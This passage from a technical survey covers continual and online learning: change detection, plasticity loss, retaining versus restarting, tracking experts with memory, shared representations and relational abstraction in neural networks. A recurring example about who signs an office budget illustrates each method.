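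The conditional prior determines how much the learner forgets. In a well-known method that Ryan Adams and David MacKay published in 2007, a change sends the learner back to the prior it started with. The method keeps a separate set of beliefs for every possible run length and gives more weight to those that predict well, so it averages over many windows instead of choosing one. Methods for gradual change instead move the beliefs a little towards the starting prior at every step:

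new mean = γ × old mean + (1 − γ) × starting mean

A smaller γ makes the learner forget faster. Another option is to leave the mean unchanged and add uncertainty, which makes the learner respond more strongly to the next example.

*Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) observes that most existing methods assume either abrupt change or gradual drift. Duran-Martin and colleagues combined the two. Their method computes the probability that the current conditions have continued:

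ν = (1 − κ)p₁ / [(1 − κ)p₁ + κp₀]

Here κ is the assumed chance of a change at each step, p₁ is the probability of the new observation under the current beliefs, and p₀ is its probability under the starting prior. If ν is above a threshold, the method mixes the old beliefs with the starting prior, using ν as the weight on the old ones. Below the threshold, it resets completely.

Suppose κ is 0.01, the threshold is 0.5, and someone from head office signs the Lisbon budget. The starting prior gives this a probability of 0.5. If the learner had given it 0.02, ν is 0.80 and most of the old belief survives. If the learner had given it only 0.001, ν is 0.17 and the learner starts again. A confident learner can therefore discard everything it has learned because one person covered for a colleague on holiday. Keeping several run lengths reduces this risk, since the learner can wait for later signatures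 before committing to one run length.

In one experiment, Duran-Martin and colleagues predicted electricity demand an hour ahead from the weather, using 31,912 observations from 2017 to 2020. Demand changed abruptly around 7 March 2020, when a Covid lockdown began. A method with only hard resets had been resetting about twice a day, probably because of the daily cycle in demand. After the lockdown began, it stopped resetting and adapted slowly. The combined method adapted quickly and had the lowest error over the whole period.

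The combined method was not always best. On simulated data with slow drift and occasional jumps, it performed about as well as two methods designed for gradual change. The hard-reset method was worst when it tracked only one run length. With more than three run lengths and a well-chosen κ, it beat the combined method but used more memory. In another test, the combined method predicted best although it detected far fewer changes than occurred. A method that detected close to the true number predicted less well, so a learner does not need an accurate history of changes to make good predictions.

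After a hard reset, the learner keeps only what the designer put in the starting prior. If the prior contained the budget rule and the parameters recorded only who runs each office, a reset would erase the names and keep the rule. The experiments use generic priors and do not test dividing knowledge this way. Some auxiliary variables also let a learner reuse stored solutions when old conditions recur.

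### When old weights make learning harder

The result of training a neural network depends on its starting weights as well as the data. According to Liu and Mou, Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams found in 2020 that networks that continue from earlier weights, a "warm start", converge faster but generalise worse.

Dohare and colleagues tested this in 2024 with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained a network on five classes, then added five more at a time, and kept training on all the earlier classes so that forgetting would not affect the result. At each stage they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same images. Starting from the old weights helped at first, but the advantage was gone after 40 classes, and with all 100 classes the continuing network was 5 percent less accurate than the one trained from scratch.

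The damage can be much worse when a network's behaviour affects the data it receives. In a second experiment, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk. The robot's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. The friction of the floor was constant, so the collapse did not require a change in the outside world. Most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning they almost never produced an output.

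Some common training techniques, including the Adam optimizer and dropout, made plasticity loss worse. Two methods that keep weights small reduced it. L2 regularization pulls every weight towards zero, and Ash and Adams's Shrink and Perturb also adds a little random noise. Dohare and colleagues had the most success with their own method, continual backpropagation, which replaces a few little-used units while training continues. It scores each unit by the average size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. It gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit does not disturb the network's predictions. It then protects the new unit from replacement until that unit has had time to learn. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the method replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates, and plasticity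 loss disappeared.

Continual backpropagation does not reset the units that the network uses most, but these units may hold outdated knowledge. A unit that helps produce "Ana signs" may still have a high score on the day Ben takes over. The method keeps the network able to learn Ben's name, but ordinary training still has to correct the old answer.

Later methods differ mainly in what they reset. In 2025, Hernandez-Garcia and other researchers proposed resetting individual weights instead of whole units. According to *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026), their method selects the least useful weights by size or gradient, then sets each to either a new random value or the mean of the initial distribution. Resetting a whole network is riskier in reinforcement learning because an untrained network may then be choosing actions, as *AltNet* (2025) points out.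 Performance drops sharply even with methods that keep several networks and reset one at a time.

Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, calculate how to change the weights as little as possible while restoring plasticity. A layer's weight matrix W stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and very uneven stretching makes further learning harder. FIRE replaces W with the closest matrix that stretches every direction equally:

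minimize ‖W − V‖² subject to VᵀV = I

If W stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.2, the new matrix V keeps the directions and changes both factors to 1. Computing V approximately adds less than 1 percent to training time. FIRE did better than ordinary continued training and standard resets on image recognition, reinforcement learning and a language model with about 0.1 billion parameters. But the networks could still train on past data after each reset, so the experiments do not establish how much old knowledge would survive without that data.

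Researchers still do not know exactly why plasticity declines. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found growing weights, dormant units and malfunctioning attention heads in their language models, but could not trace the decline to a single cause. Larger models declined later, which suggests that restarting them is less urgent. The model with 83 million parameters declined only after seven cycles through the eight languages, or 280 billion tokens, while the two smallest declined after one cycle.

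### How long conditions must last to justify a restart

Even a network that keeps its plasticity may do better if it discards its old weights and past data. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) compares two learners on a series of tasks. One continues from its old weights and replays data from all past tasks along with the current one. The other resets its weights at the start of each task and trains only on current data. Both make the same number of updates and are judged by their average error during learning, so slow learning counts against them.

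A restart costs the learner extra errors while it relearns what it knew. Lanzillota and colleagues call the average excess error before a learner settles its transient error. Retention has a different cost, which they call instability. This is how much worse the replaying learner is than the restarted one after both have settled, because its weights are a compromise between past and present tasks. The benefit of retention is therefore

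benefit = (transient error of restarting − transient error of retaining) − instability

Relearning happens once per task, while the cost of the compromise recurs at every step. If the instability is positive, there is a critical task duration beyond which restarting wins:

critical duration = extra cumulative error from restarting / instability

Suppose relearning adds 300 units of error in total, and the compromise adds 0.05 per step. Retention is then better for tasks shorter than 6,000 steps, and restarting is better for longer ones. Restarting is better for long tasks, even though the world changes rarely, because a new network has time to recover from its poor start. If the instability is zero or negative, the analysis predicts no task length at which retention becomes harmful.

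The experiments support this account. CLEAR is a collection of photographs in ten classes whose appearance changed gradually between 2004 and 2014. With 3,000 training steps per period, the replaying learner averaged 68.1 percent accuracy and the restarting learner 46.5 percent. With 12,000 steps, the gap narrowed to 73.2 against 64.1 percent, but the restarting learner never overtook the replaying one, because the instability was close to zero. On a series of five unrelated image datasets, restarting did better, at 47.0 percent against 43.0 percent. It also did better on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with an average success rate of 51 percent against 27 percent, though results varied widely.

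Lanzillota and colleagues then altered another image collection in two ways. In one version, they rearranged some of the pixels for each task but kept the labels, so only the inputs changed (virtual drift). In the other, they randomly reassigned some labels, so the same image had different correct answers in different tasks (real drift). Instability was higher with real drift, which made old data more of a burden than virtual drift did.

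A learner can also replay only a window of recent tasks. For losses shaped like a parabola, the best window provably depends on how the ideal parameters move. If they stay within a bounded region, replaying everything is best in the long run. If they move steadily in one direction, only the current task is worth using. If they wander at random, the best window has a finite length. In simulations of random wandering, the best window was 173 tasks when each task lasted one step, 17 tasks when each lasted ten, and two tasks when each lasted a hundred, which is between 170 and 200 steps of data in every case. The best window also depends on the learning rate, so a designer cannot derive it from the environment alone.

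The analysis assumes that the learner knows when each task begins, but a deployed system usually has to infer this. The proofs about the best window do not cover deep networks. The image and robot experiments change the weights and the data together, so they do not show how well a network would do if it kept its old weights but did not replay old data. The paper leaves that comparison to future work, although it is the closest to continuing to train a model on new data.

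Instability also depends on how a learner represents its data. If it records each budget signature by the signer's name and replays them all, it trains on contradictory answers about Lisbon, some naming Ana and others Ben. The case for discarding the old examples grows stronger the longer Ben stays. If the learner instead records each signature as "the person who runs the office signs its budget", the examples all agree, and the old ones remain useful until head office changes the rule.

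## Reusing earlier knowledge when old conditions return

Suppose Ana and Ben take turns running the Lisbon office, switching every few months. A learner that starts again at each handover has to relearn a name it once knew, although it only needs to remember two. Bounds based on path length do not reflect the benefit of remembering, because they count every return as a new move. Other work measures how much a learner can save when conditions recur.

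### Prediction with expert advice

The clearest results concern prediction with expert advice. The learner has N experts, each of which is a source of predictions, such as a weather model or a fixed rule. In each round the learner sees all the experts' predictions, combines them into its own, and then observes the true answer and every expert's loss. It keeps a weight for each expert, starting at 1/N, and updates these weights at a fixed rate η, in the same way that Ader updates the weights of its copies of online gradient descent.

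The guarantee is easiest to derive for logarithmic loss. Each expert gives a probability for every possible answer, and its loss is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to the answer that occurred. With the right η, the weights follow Bayes' rule, and the learner's probability for the whole series of answers is the average of the experts' probabilities for that series. This average is at least 1/N times the best expert's probability, so the learner loses at most log₂ N bits more than the best expert. For a million experts that is about 20 bits, however long the series is. For squared loss, with a suitable way of combining predictions, the extra loss is at most about 0.35 log₂ N.

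As with Ader, these weights respond slowly to a change, since an expert that has lost 50 bits more than the leader must win back all 50 before it has much influence. Fixed Share, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published in 1998, avoids this by spreading a small share α of the total weight evenly after every round:

next weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α/N

No weight can now fall below α/N. With a million experts and α = 0.01, the minimum is one hundred-millionth. An expert that doubles its weight relative to the others every round climbs from there to half the total in about 27 rounds.

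*Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (Robinson and Herbster, 2021) gives a bound for Fixed Share. Its regret against a sequence of experts that switches k times is at most (k + 1) log₂ N bits, plus a term for locating the switches. The bound includes log₂ N bits for finding an expert among all N after every switch, even if the learner has found the same expert before.

### Counting the possible sequences

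In 2000 Yoav Freund asked whether a learner can do better when the best expert switches k times among only m of the N experts. If the learner treated each such sequence of experts as a single expert, its regret would be at most the logarithm of the number of sequences. Counting the sequences therefore shows how much recurrence could reduce regret.

Take a million experts, a pool of four and 100 switches, and leave out the cost of locating the switches, which is the same either way. Naming an expert afresh for each of the 101 stretches takes 101 × 19.9, or about 2,000 bits. The alternative is to name the pool once and then choose within it:

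m log₂(N/m) + k log₂ m = 72 + 200 ≈ 270 bits

The exact count is lower still, about 236 bits, because each switch must go to one of the other three experts.

Freund's own method ran Fixed Share on every possible pool, but a million experts form about 4 × 10²² pools of four. In *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, Bousquet and Warmuth (2002) proved that, even with hindsight, deciding whether some sequence of this kind has zero loss is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in general.

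### Mixing past posteriors

An online learner can nevertheless get much of the saving without searching for the pool. A posterior is the set of weights that the learner holds after a round's update. Fixed Share mixes a little of the starting weights into the latest posterior, while Bousquet and Warmuth's method mixes in a little of all the earlier posteriors. In its simplest form,

next weights = (1 − α) × latest posterior + α × average of all earlier posteriors

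Suppose an expert held nearly all the weight for a quarter of the game so far and has done badly since. Its average past weight is about 0.25, so with α = 0.01 its weight cannot fall below about 0.0025. If its relative weight then starts doubling every round, it reaches half the total in about nine rounds instead of 27. Experts that have never done well get almost nothing from the average, so the past weights favour the pool's members without the learner having to identify them.

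A second version gives more weight to recent posteriors and has a better proven bound. The learner must store all its old weights, or an approximation that uses about N log t numbers by round t. The simple average needs only 2N numbers and did essentially as well in Bousquet and Warmuth's experiments.

In one of these experiments, 20,000 experts made predictions for 1,400 rounds. Three of them took turns being the best, in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, for 200 rounds at a time. Fixed Share had a similar burst of extra loss after every switch, while mixing past posteriors had smaller bursts whenever an earlier expert returned. In another experiment, ten experts took turns in a fixed cycle. Fixed Share was slightly better during the first cycle, when every good expert was new, so memory makes predictions slightly worse when nothing recurs. Mixing past posteriors was better from the second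 cycle on.

Fixed Share and mixing past posteriors differed most when one expert was best for 200 rounds at a time and another for only 50. The short stretches ended before Fixed Share could shift its weight, and it did worse than a learner that never adapted. Mixing past posteriors also missed the first few short stretches, but each one left the second expert with a higher weight, and after about five it could switch in time.

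The guarantee is weaker than the count suggests, because the bounds for the efficient algorithms include the term for locating the switches almost twice. Robinson and Herbster reduced this term by using a running average of past posteriors, in which the weight on each older posterior shrinks by a constant factor per round. If every switch goes to a new expert, their method with its best setting becomes Fixed Share. The table applies the proven bounds, including the term for locating the switches, to the same example with 10,000 rounds.

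| Method | Bound on regret, in bits |
|---|---|
| Fixed Share | 2,820 |
| Mixing past posteriors | 2,050 |
| Robinson and Herbster's version | 1,830 |
| Treating every sequence as an expert (impractical) | 1,040 |

These figures assume that the designer knows k and, for the third row, m, which is rarely true in practice.

Mixing past posteriors lacked a full Bayesian justification for a decade, until *Putting Bayes to sleep* (Adamskiy, Warmuth and Koolen, 2012) provided one in which each expert is awake in some rounds and asleep in others. A sleeping expert makes no predictions and keeps its weight, so it is not penalized in conditions that do not suit it.

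Recurrence helps much less if the learner observes only the loss of the option it chose. Zheng, Luo, Diakonikolas and Wang (2019) point out in *Equipping Experts/Bandits with Long-term Memory* that the learner must then keep trying options to find out which is best, and the extra loss from this exploration far outweighs the benefit of memory unless most losses are zero.

### What a returning expert should have learned

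If the experts learn, a returning expert's predictions depend on what it trained on while another expert was in use. Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Freezing and Sleeping*, illustrate this with a block of ones, a block of zeros and another block of ones. Suppose each block has 100 rounds, and an expert estimates the probability of a one from the share of ones it has seen. If it trains on all the rounds, its estimate reaches 0.99 in the first block, falls to 0.50 in the second, and recovers only to 0.67 by the end of the third. An expert trained only on the blocks of ones starts the third block at 0.99.

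Koolen and van Erven distinguish two ways to withhold the other data from an expert. A frozen expert resumes exactly where it stopped, like a television programme after an advertising break. A sleeping expert also receives no data, but it accounts for the time that has passed, as when a programme has continued while the viewer watched another channel. They give an efficient algorithm for each case, with guarantees much like those for mixing past posteriors, but these algorithms need access to the experts' internal workings.

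Separate experts can also preserve outdated knowledge. Suppose a learner keeps one model for Ana's terms in Lisbon and another for Ben's, and head office takes over the budgets while Ben is in charge. When Ana returns, the learner goes back to her model, which still contains the old budget rule. If the learner had stored the rule apart from the names, it could have corrected the rule once for both.

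### When the decisions are continuous

A list of experts is finite, but a model with d adjustable parameters has infinitely many settings. Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, asked Freund's question for this case. The comparison sequence switches at most k times among at most m settings, and the learner doesn't know the settings or when the switches happen.

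The answer depends on the shape of the loss. A loss f is exp-concave if, for some positive number a, the function e^(−a·f(x)) is concave, so a straight line between two points on its graph never runs above the graph. The squared error of a prediction that adds up d weighted inputs is exp-concave as long as the inputs and weights are bounded. In each round, this loss curves in only one direction, so one example gives little information about most of the parameters. The best efficient methods relearn all d parameters after every switch, for a total regret of order dk, ignoring logarithmic factors.

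Reuse could reduce the regret to order md + k. The learner would cover the space of settings with a fine grid, treat each grid point as an expert, and mix past posteriors. Exp-concavity ensures that a weighted average of grid points predicts well enough for the guarantee to carry over. The logarithm of the number of grid points is about d log T, which keeps the regret low. But with 1,000 parameters and a billion rounds, the number of grid points could have more than 9,000 digits.

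The table shows the orders of regret for d = 1,000, k = 100, m = 2 and a billion rounds, without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Loss | Relearning after each switch | Best possible with reuse and unlimited computation |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, without curvature | √(kT) ≈ 316,000 | √(kT) ≈ 316,000 |
| Exp-concave | dk = 100,000 | md + k = 2,100 |
| Strongly convex | k = 100 | k = 100 |

Reusing earlier knowledge has much room to reduce regret only when losses are exp-concave. For strongly convex losses, which curve in every direction, relearning adds little regret, and the amount does not grow with the number of parameters. For losses without curvature, an adversary can force regret of order √(kT) even when the comparison sequence uses only two points.

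Assos and colleagues showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can close the gap completely, even for m = 2, if a version of the planted-clique conjecture is true. The conjecture concerns hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can each join several points. In a random hypergraph, a coin flip decides whether a link joins each group of points. A planted hypergraph also contains a hidden set of points in which every group has a link. According to the conjecture, no polynomial-time test can reliably distinguish the two when the hidden set is much smaller than the square root of the number of points.

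The proof turns each possible link into one round of an online learning problem. The answer is +1 if the link exists and −1 if it does not, and the loss is a squared error in one of the d parameters. In the random hypergraph, the answers are coin flips, so the chance that a learner beats always predicting 0 by more than z is at most e^(−z). In the planted hypergraph, a sequence that switches between 0 and one other setting does much better than always predicting 0. An efficient learner with low enough regret would also do much better, so its total loss could be used to detect the hidden set, which would disprove the conjecture. The AI model GPT-6 Astra proposed the central idea of this argument.

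The resulting lower limit for efficient algorithms is about k√d, or 3,200 in the example. That is more than the 2,100 possible with unlimited computation but far less than 100,000, so an efficient algorithm might still achieve most of the saving, though nobody has found one. When there are fewer than about √d switches (32 in the example), the limit falls below the order of md + k, so it doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm that does as well as one with unlimited computation.

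### Sharing part of a solution

A pool of old solutions helps only if an old solution becomes correct again. If Ana leaves for good and Ben takes over, none of the stored solutions include Ben, but the budget rule still applies. A learner can also save effort by keeping the part of a solution that stays the same and relearning only the rest.

Alquier, Mai and Pontil (2016), in *Regret Bounds for Lifelong Learning*, proved early guarantees for a learner that refines a shared representation from one task to the next. Much of the later work uses linear bandits, where in each round the learner picks an action and observes only a noisy reward that depends on d hidden parameters. The tasks share a representation if every task's parameters are a combination of the same r directions. A learner that knows these directions has to find only r numbers per task instead of d. *Representation Learning for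 Context-Dependent Decision-Making* (2022) explains that this greatly lowers the minimum regret when r is much smaller than d.

Usually the learner must discover the directions as well. Earlier methods for tasks that arrive in sequence assumed that the tasks were diverse enough to reveal all the directions early on. Duong, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond Task Diversity*, gave the first useful bound without this assumption. For n tasks of L rounds each, and a particular shape of action set, the regret is of order

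nr√L + (nL)^(2/3)·d·r^(1/3) + nd² + Lrd

compared with nd√L for learning each task separately. The first term is the cost of learning r numbers in every task, and the others come from finding the directions and working with an imperfect estimate of them.

Suppose d is 20, r is 2 and each task lasts 10,000 rounds. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the bound for 100 tasks is about 710,000, which is worse than the 200,000 for separate learning. The two bounds are equal at nearly 1,300 tasks. With 10,000 tasks, sharing lowers the bound by about 40 percent, and with a million tasks by about 64 percent. A shared representation may therefore need many tasks before it improves on separate learning.

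The gain comes sooner when tasks run at the same time. In *Near-optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL* (2021), the regret per task for M simultaneous tasks of T rounds is of order √(drT) + d√(rT/M). For 100 tasks with the same d, r and length, this is about 900, compared with 2,000 for separate learning. Lee, Toso and colleagues (2024), in *Regret Analysis of Multi-task Representation Learning for Linear-Quadratic Adaptive Control*, found that H controllers sharing a representation can each have regret of order √(T/H), but only when exploration is easy. According to *Joint Representation Training in Sequential Tasks with Shared Structure* (2022), sharing is worthwhile only when r is much smaller than both d and the number of tasks.

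All these bounds assume that the shared directions never change. In the Lisbon example, this would mean that the budget rule stays the same forever, even as managers change. The bounds do not show how quickly a learner would recover if head office changed the rule. A set of shared directions is also much simpler than a rule about who signs what.

### Analogies with past environments

*Analogy as Nonparametric Bayesian Inference over Relational Systems* (Battleday and Griffiths, 2020) describes a learner that reuses explicitly relational knowledge. A relational system in this model consists of classes of entities and a table of how likely members of each class are to interact. For magnets, iron objects and plastic objects, the table would show that magnets attract magnets and iron, while plastic attracts nothing. The learner stores the table and the share of entities in each class, but no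 individual objects, so each stored system is a relational abstraction.

When the learner enters a new environment, it observes some interactions between unfamiliar entities and has to predict others. It may interpret them through any of its K stored systems or build a new one. Before it sees any data, the probabilities are

each stored system: 1/(K + τ)
a new system: τ/(K + τ)

where τ sets how readily the learner treats an environment as new. The learner then multiplies each probability by how well that system explains the observed interactions, averaging over ways of assigning the entities to classes. Its predictions are an average over all K + 1 systems with these weights. The model is "nonparametric" because the number of systems can grow with experience.

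To build a new system, the learner uses the infinite relational model, which Charles Kemp and colleagues introduced in 2006. This model does not fix the number of classes in advance. If i entities already have classes, the next one joins a class of size s with probability s/(i + γ) and starts a new class with probability γ/(i + γ). Entities are therefore more likely to join large classes, which favours simple explanations. The method can learn any pattern of interactions between classes, but it needs more data than reusing a stored system that fits.

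The learner relies on the analogy at first and moves to a theory of its own as evidence accumulates. Suppose one stored system gives each observed interaction a probability of 0.7, while the new system gives 0.5 for each of the first five and 0.9 for each one after that. If the two start out equally likely, the stored system is ahead by about 5 to 1 after five observations, and the new system is ahead by about 28 to 1 after 20 more.

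If the learner could calculate all these probabilities exactly, its logarithmic loss would be at most log₂(K + τ) bits more than that of the best stored system. For 100 stored systems and τ = 1, this is less than 7 bits. As with a list of experts, many irrelevant memories would add little to the loss. However, the exact calculation is intractable, and the experiments relied on random sampling and an estimate that is known to be unstable.

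Battleday and Griffiths tested the model on randomly generated systems and on systems built from the links between Wikipedia categories. Each test environment had 30 entities and 900 possible interactions. The learner saw between 10 and 90 percent of the interactions and predicted a separate 10 percent. About five stored systems were enough to match the infinite relational model on the random data, and about two on the Wikipedia data. A model that combined two stored systems with the option of a new one predicted better than either approach alone, although the researchers chose τ after the fact to give the best results.

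When the learner had few stored systems, it did shift from analogy to new theory, but less than the researchers had expected. They suspect that environments with 30 entities are too simple to need a new theory, since learners with 10 or 100 stored systems did extremely well throughout. Some of the best analogies matched only one broad feature, such as a tendency for entities to interact mainly within their own class, so a learner could succeed on these tests without finding a detailed correspondence.

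A later version of the work compared the model with people's predictions in games with coloured blocks. To fit their answers, the model had to give the option of a new theory a weight of 600, compared with about 1 for each remembered game. The researchers attribute this to the infinite relational model spreading its probability over too many possible theories, so that a new theory needs a much larger weight to compete with a specific memory.

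The model also assumes that the learner knows when it has entered a new environment and that the relations stay the same while it is there. Mixing past posteriors needs neither assumption, but it can only return to experts from a fixed list. A learner on a stream would have to both notice that conditions have changed and recognise an old pattern among new entities. None of these bounds or experiments covers the two together.

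## Learning a relation apart from the things it relates

A learner can recognise an old pattern among new entities only if it separates the pattern from the entities in which it first appeared. People can do this, though less readily than one might expect. Some neural networks can too, if their design keeps information about the entities away from the part that learns the pattern.

### How people carry relations to a new case

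*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) proposes that an analogy carries relations from a familiar case to a new one and leaves behind most properties of the objects. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system concludes that electrons revolve around the nucleus as planets revolve around the sun, but not that the nucleus is yellow like the sun. In this theory, "yellow" is an attribute, because it describes one object, and "revolves around" is a relation, because it links two. The number of features the objects share matters little. The comparison 3:6::2:4 is no better than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, because the analogy depends only on the second number in each pair being twice the first.

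Suppose someone knows the Lisbon office well and wants to understand the one in Porto. They pair Ana with Carla, and each thing in Lisbon with its counterpart in Porto, and then apply three rules:

- Drop attributes: tall(Ana) does not carry over.
- Keep relations: runs(Ana, Lisbon office) becomes runs(Carla, Porto office).
- Prefer connected relations: causes[runs(Ana, Lisbon office), signs(Ana, Lisbon budget)] carries over as a whole.

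The last rule, the systematicity principle, is that people favour relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. The sun is hotter and more massive than the planets, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom, because mass is connected to force, distance and motion, and heat is not. These connections can also help after a change. If the attraction between the sun and a planet weakened, the distance between them would grow, so a person who knows the system can revise both relations after learning that one has changed.

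Gentner calls a comparison an abstraction when placeholders replace the objects in the familiar case, as in "the atom is a central force system". The budget rule is an abstraction in this sense. The mapping rules depend only on the form of the knowledge, so they carry over an outdated relation as readily as a current one. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) reports general agreement that people align cases by their relations.

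The theory describes what people do once they have two cases in mind, but they often fail to think of the familiar one. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, used a problem in which a doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays, but a ray strong enough to do so would also damage the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by having his troops converge on it. As Pedone et al. (2001) note, about 10 percent of people found the solution without reading any story. About 20 percent of those who read one used it unprompted, but participants usually found the solution after a hint that the story might help, so they had remembered what they needed without noticing that it applied.

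In 1983 Gick and Holyoak tested whether comparing two cases makes the shared idea easier to use. Some participants read two stories, such as the military one and one about fighting a fire, and wrote down how the stories were alike. They then tried the radiation problem, first without a hint and then with one. Those who had read two stories found the solution more often than those who had read one, both before the hint and overall. The researchers also rated the descriptions at three levels, based on how fully they expressed the idea of convergence. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), people who wrote better descriptions were more likely to solve the problem, with or without the hint.

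Gick and Holyoak concluded that comparison leaves people with a schema, an abstract representation of a type of problem, which they can apply to new cases. The link between the written descriptions and success on the problem is only a correlation, and people who describe the stories well may also be better at solving problems. The participants saw the problem immediately after the stories. In 1986, Spencer and Weisberg found no transfer when a delay or a change of context separated the two, and a learner on a stream usually faces both.

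### Passing on comparisons and nothing else

Nothing in the design of a standard neural network makes it discard the attributes of objects. If every example of a rule involves Ana, the network can learn a rule that depends on Ana. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) describe a family of networks designed to prevent this in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*. One part of the network processes the objects, and the part that learns the task receives only comparisons between them. They call this restriction a relational bottleneck.

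For an input made up of objects x₁, …, x_N, the information that passes through the bottleneck is

R = {r(xᵢ, xⱼ) for all i ≠ j}

where r is a function that compares two objects. The network loses nothing of use if R contains all the information in the input about the correct answer Y:

I(R; Y) = I(X; Y)

Here, I denotes mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Webb, Frankland and colleagues call a task relational if some R meets this condition.

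The comparison is usually a dot product. The network represents each object as a list of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose a star is (1, 0) and a moon is (0, 1). In the sequence star, moon, star, comparing the first and third images gives 1, and the other two comparisons give 0. If a leaf and a bell have similarly distinct representations, the sequence leaf, bell, leaf gives the same three numbers. The part of the network that learns the task receives the same input for both sequences, so what it learns from one also applies to the other.

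In the Lisbon example, the useful comparison is whether the person who signs the budget also runs the office. The answer stays the same when Ben replaces Ana, but the network must get an up-to-date record of who runs each office from somewhere else.

### The Emergent Symbol Binding Network

Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, built one of the first networks of this kind, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN). It has an encoder that processes images, a controller that learns the task, and a memory that connects them. Each entry in the memory pairs an image with a key, a list of numbers that the controller produces and can use as a label. For every image in a problem, the network goes through five steps:

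1. The encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, z.
2. The controller produces a new key without access to z. It uses only its own internal state and what the memory returned for the previous image.
3. The memory computes the dot product of z with every stored image and converts these scores into weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to 1.
4. The memory returns a weighted average of the stored keys, so the keys of similar images count most. It also returns a confidence value, which reflects how good the match was.
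5. The memory stores the new key together with z.

In symbols, the memory returns

g · Σ wᵢ (kᵢ, cᵢ)

where kᵢ is a stored key, cᵢ is the confidence in that match, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that the controller sets. The image representations affect the weights and confidence values but never reach the controller themselves. After the last image, the controller takes one more step to process what the memory returned and then gives its answer.

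Suppose the first row of a problem shows a star, a moon and a star, and the second row shows a leaf, a bell and a gap. The memory stores the first star with a key that serves as "first image" and the moon with one that serves as "second image". When the star appears again, it matches the first entry, so the memory returns the "first image" key and the controller can identify the pattern as ABA. The correct image for the gap is the one that makes the memory return the key stored with the leaf. The network learns to use the keys this way during training, because they are the only information about the images that the controller receives. On a related task, Webb, Sinha and Cohen found that the keys were nearly the same for images from training and for images the network had never seen.

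This problem comes from Webb, Sinha and Cohen's identity-rules test, which they based on research with infants. Gary Marcus and colleagues reported in 1999 that seven-month-olds who have heard syllables in an ABA pattern recognise it in new syllables. In the network version, each problem follows an ABA, ABB or AAA pattern, and the network has to complete the second row from four choices, so guessing would give 25 percent accuracy. The problems are made from 100 images, each showing a different written character. In the hardest condition, the networks trained on problems made from only five of the images and were then tested on 10,000 problems made only from the other 95. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of ten trained networks of each type.

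| Images withheld from training | ESBN | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| 50 | 99.6 | 97.1 | 97.7 |
| 85 | 99.9 | 92.0 | 92.1 |
| 95 | 99.2 | 67.1 | 62.5 |

The transformer is the standard architecture for language models, and the LSTM is an older design for processing sequences. Both did well with 50 training images and still reached 92 percent with 15, so a standard network can also learn a relation that applies to new objects, though it needs more variety in training. Every condition had a similar number of training problems, between 8,640 and 10,000, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the drop in the last row. Frequent change could therefore help a learner on a stream. If the offices keep getting new managers, names become a poor guide to who signs. A long period with the same few managers gives the learner little evidence to distinguish the rule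 from the names.

Part of the ESBN's success came from rescaling the representation of each image relative to the other images in the same problem, which all the networks in the table did. Without rescaling, the ESBN scored 95.2 percent with 95 images withheld, and the transformer scored 38.6 percent. On a simpler task, deciding whether two images are the same, the ESBN did no better than chance without rescaling. The confidence values were also essential for that task, because the controller's answer depends on how good the best match is. They made no difference to the identity rules, where finding the best match is enough.

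Another experiment supports the claim that the separation itself matters. Webb, Sinha and Cohen replaced the trained encoder with a random one. The ESBN still solved every identity-rules problem with new images, while the transformer's accuracy fell to 27.5 percent. The ESBN also learned most tasks in 100 to 200 training updates, while the other networks needed thousands or tens of thousands. But all the tasks were small puzzles that depended only on whether images were the same. The researchers left open whether such a strict separation would limit what the network can learn on other tasks.

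### Relations that run one way

Unlike sameness, the relation "runs" has a direction. Ana runs the office, but the office does not run Ana. A plain dot product cannot capture this difference because it gives the same result in either direction. Webb, Frankland and colleagues describe a later network, the Abstractor, that solves this by giving every object two representations, one for each side of the relation. The comparison r(xᵢ, xⱼ) = φ(xᵢ) · ψ(xⱼ) can then differ from r(xⱼ, xᵢ). With suitable functions φ and ψ, this form can approximate any relation between two objects. The Abstractor learned to sort objects by a greater-than relation much faster than a transformer.

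Ordinary transformers can learn one-way relations too, but whether they generalise depends on how they receive the facts. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, tested small transformers on transitive inference, a standard task in research on animals and people. The learner is told that A ranks above B, B above C and so on, and then has to compare items it has never seen together, such as B and D. In one version, seven images had a fixed order and the network learned only from neighbouring pairs. It stored the order in its weights and scored above chance on pairs at every distance, doing better when the items were farther apart.

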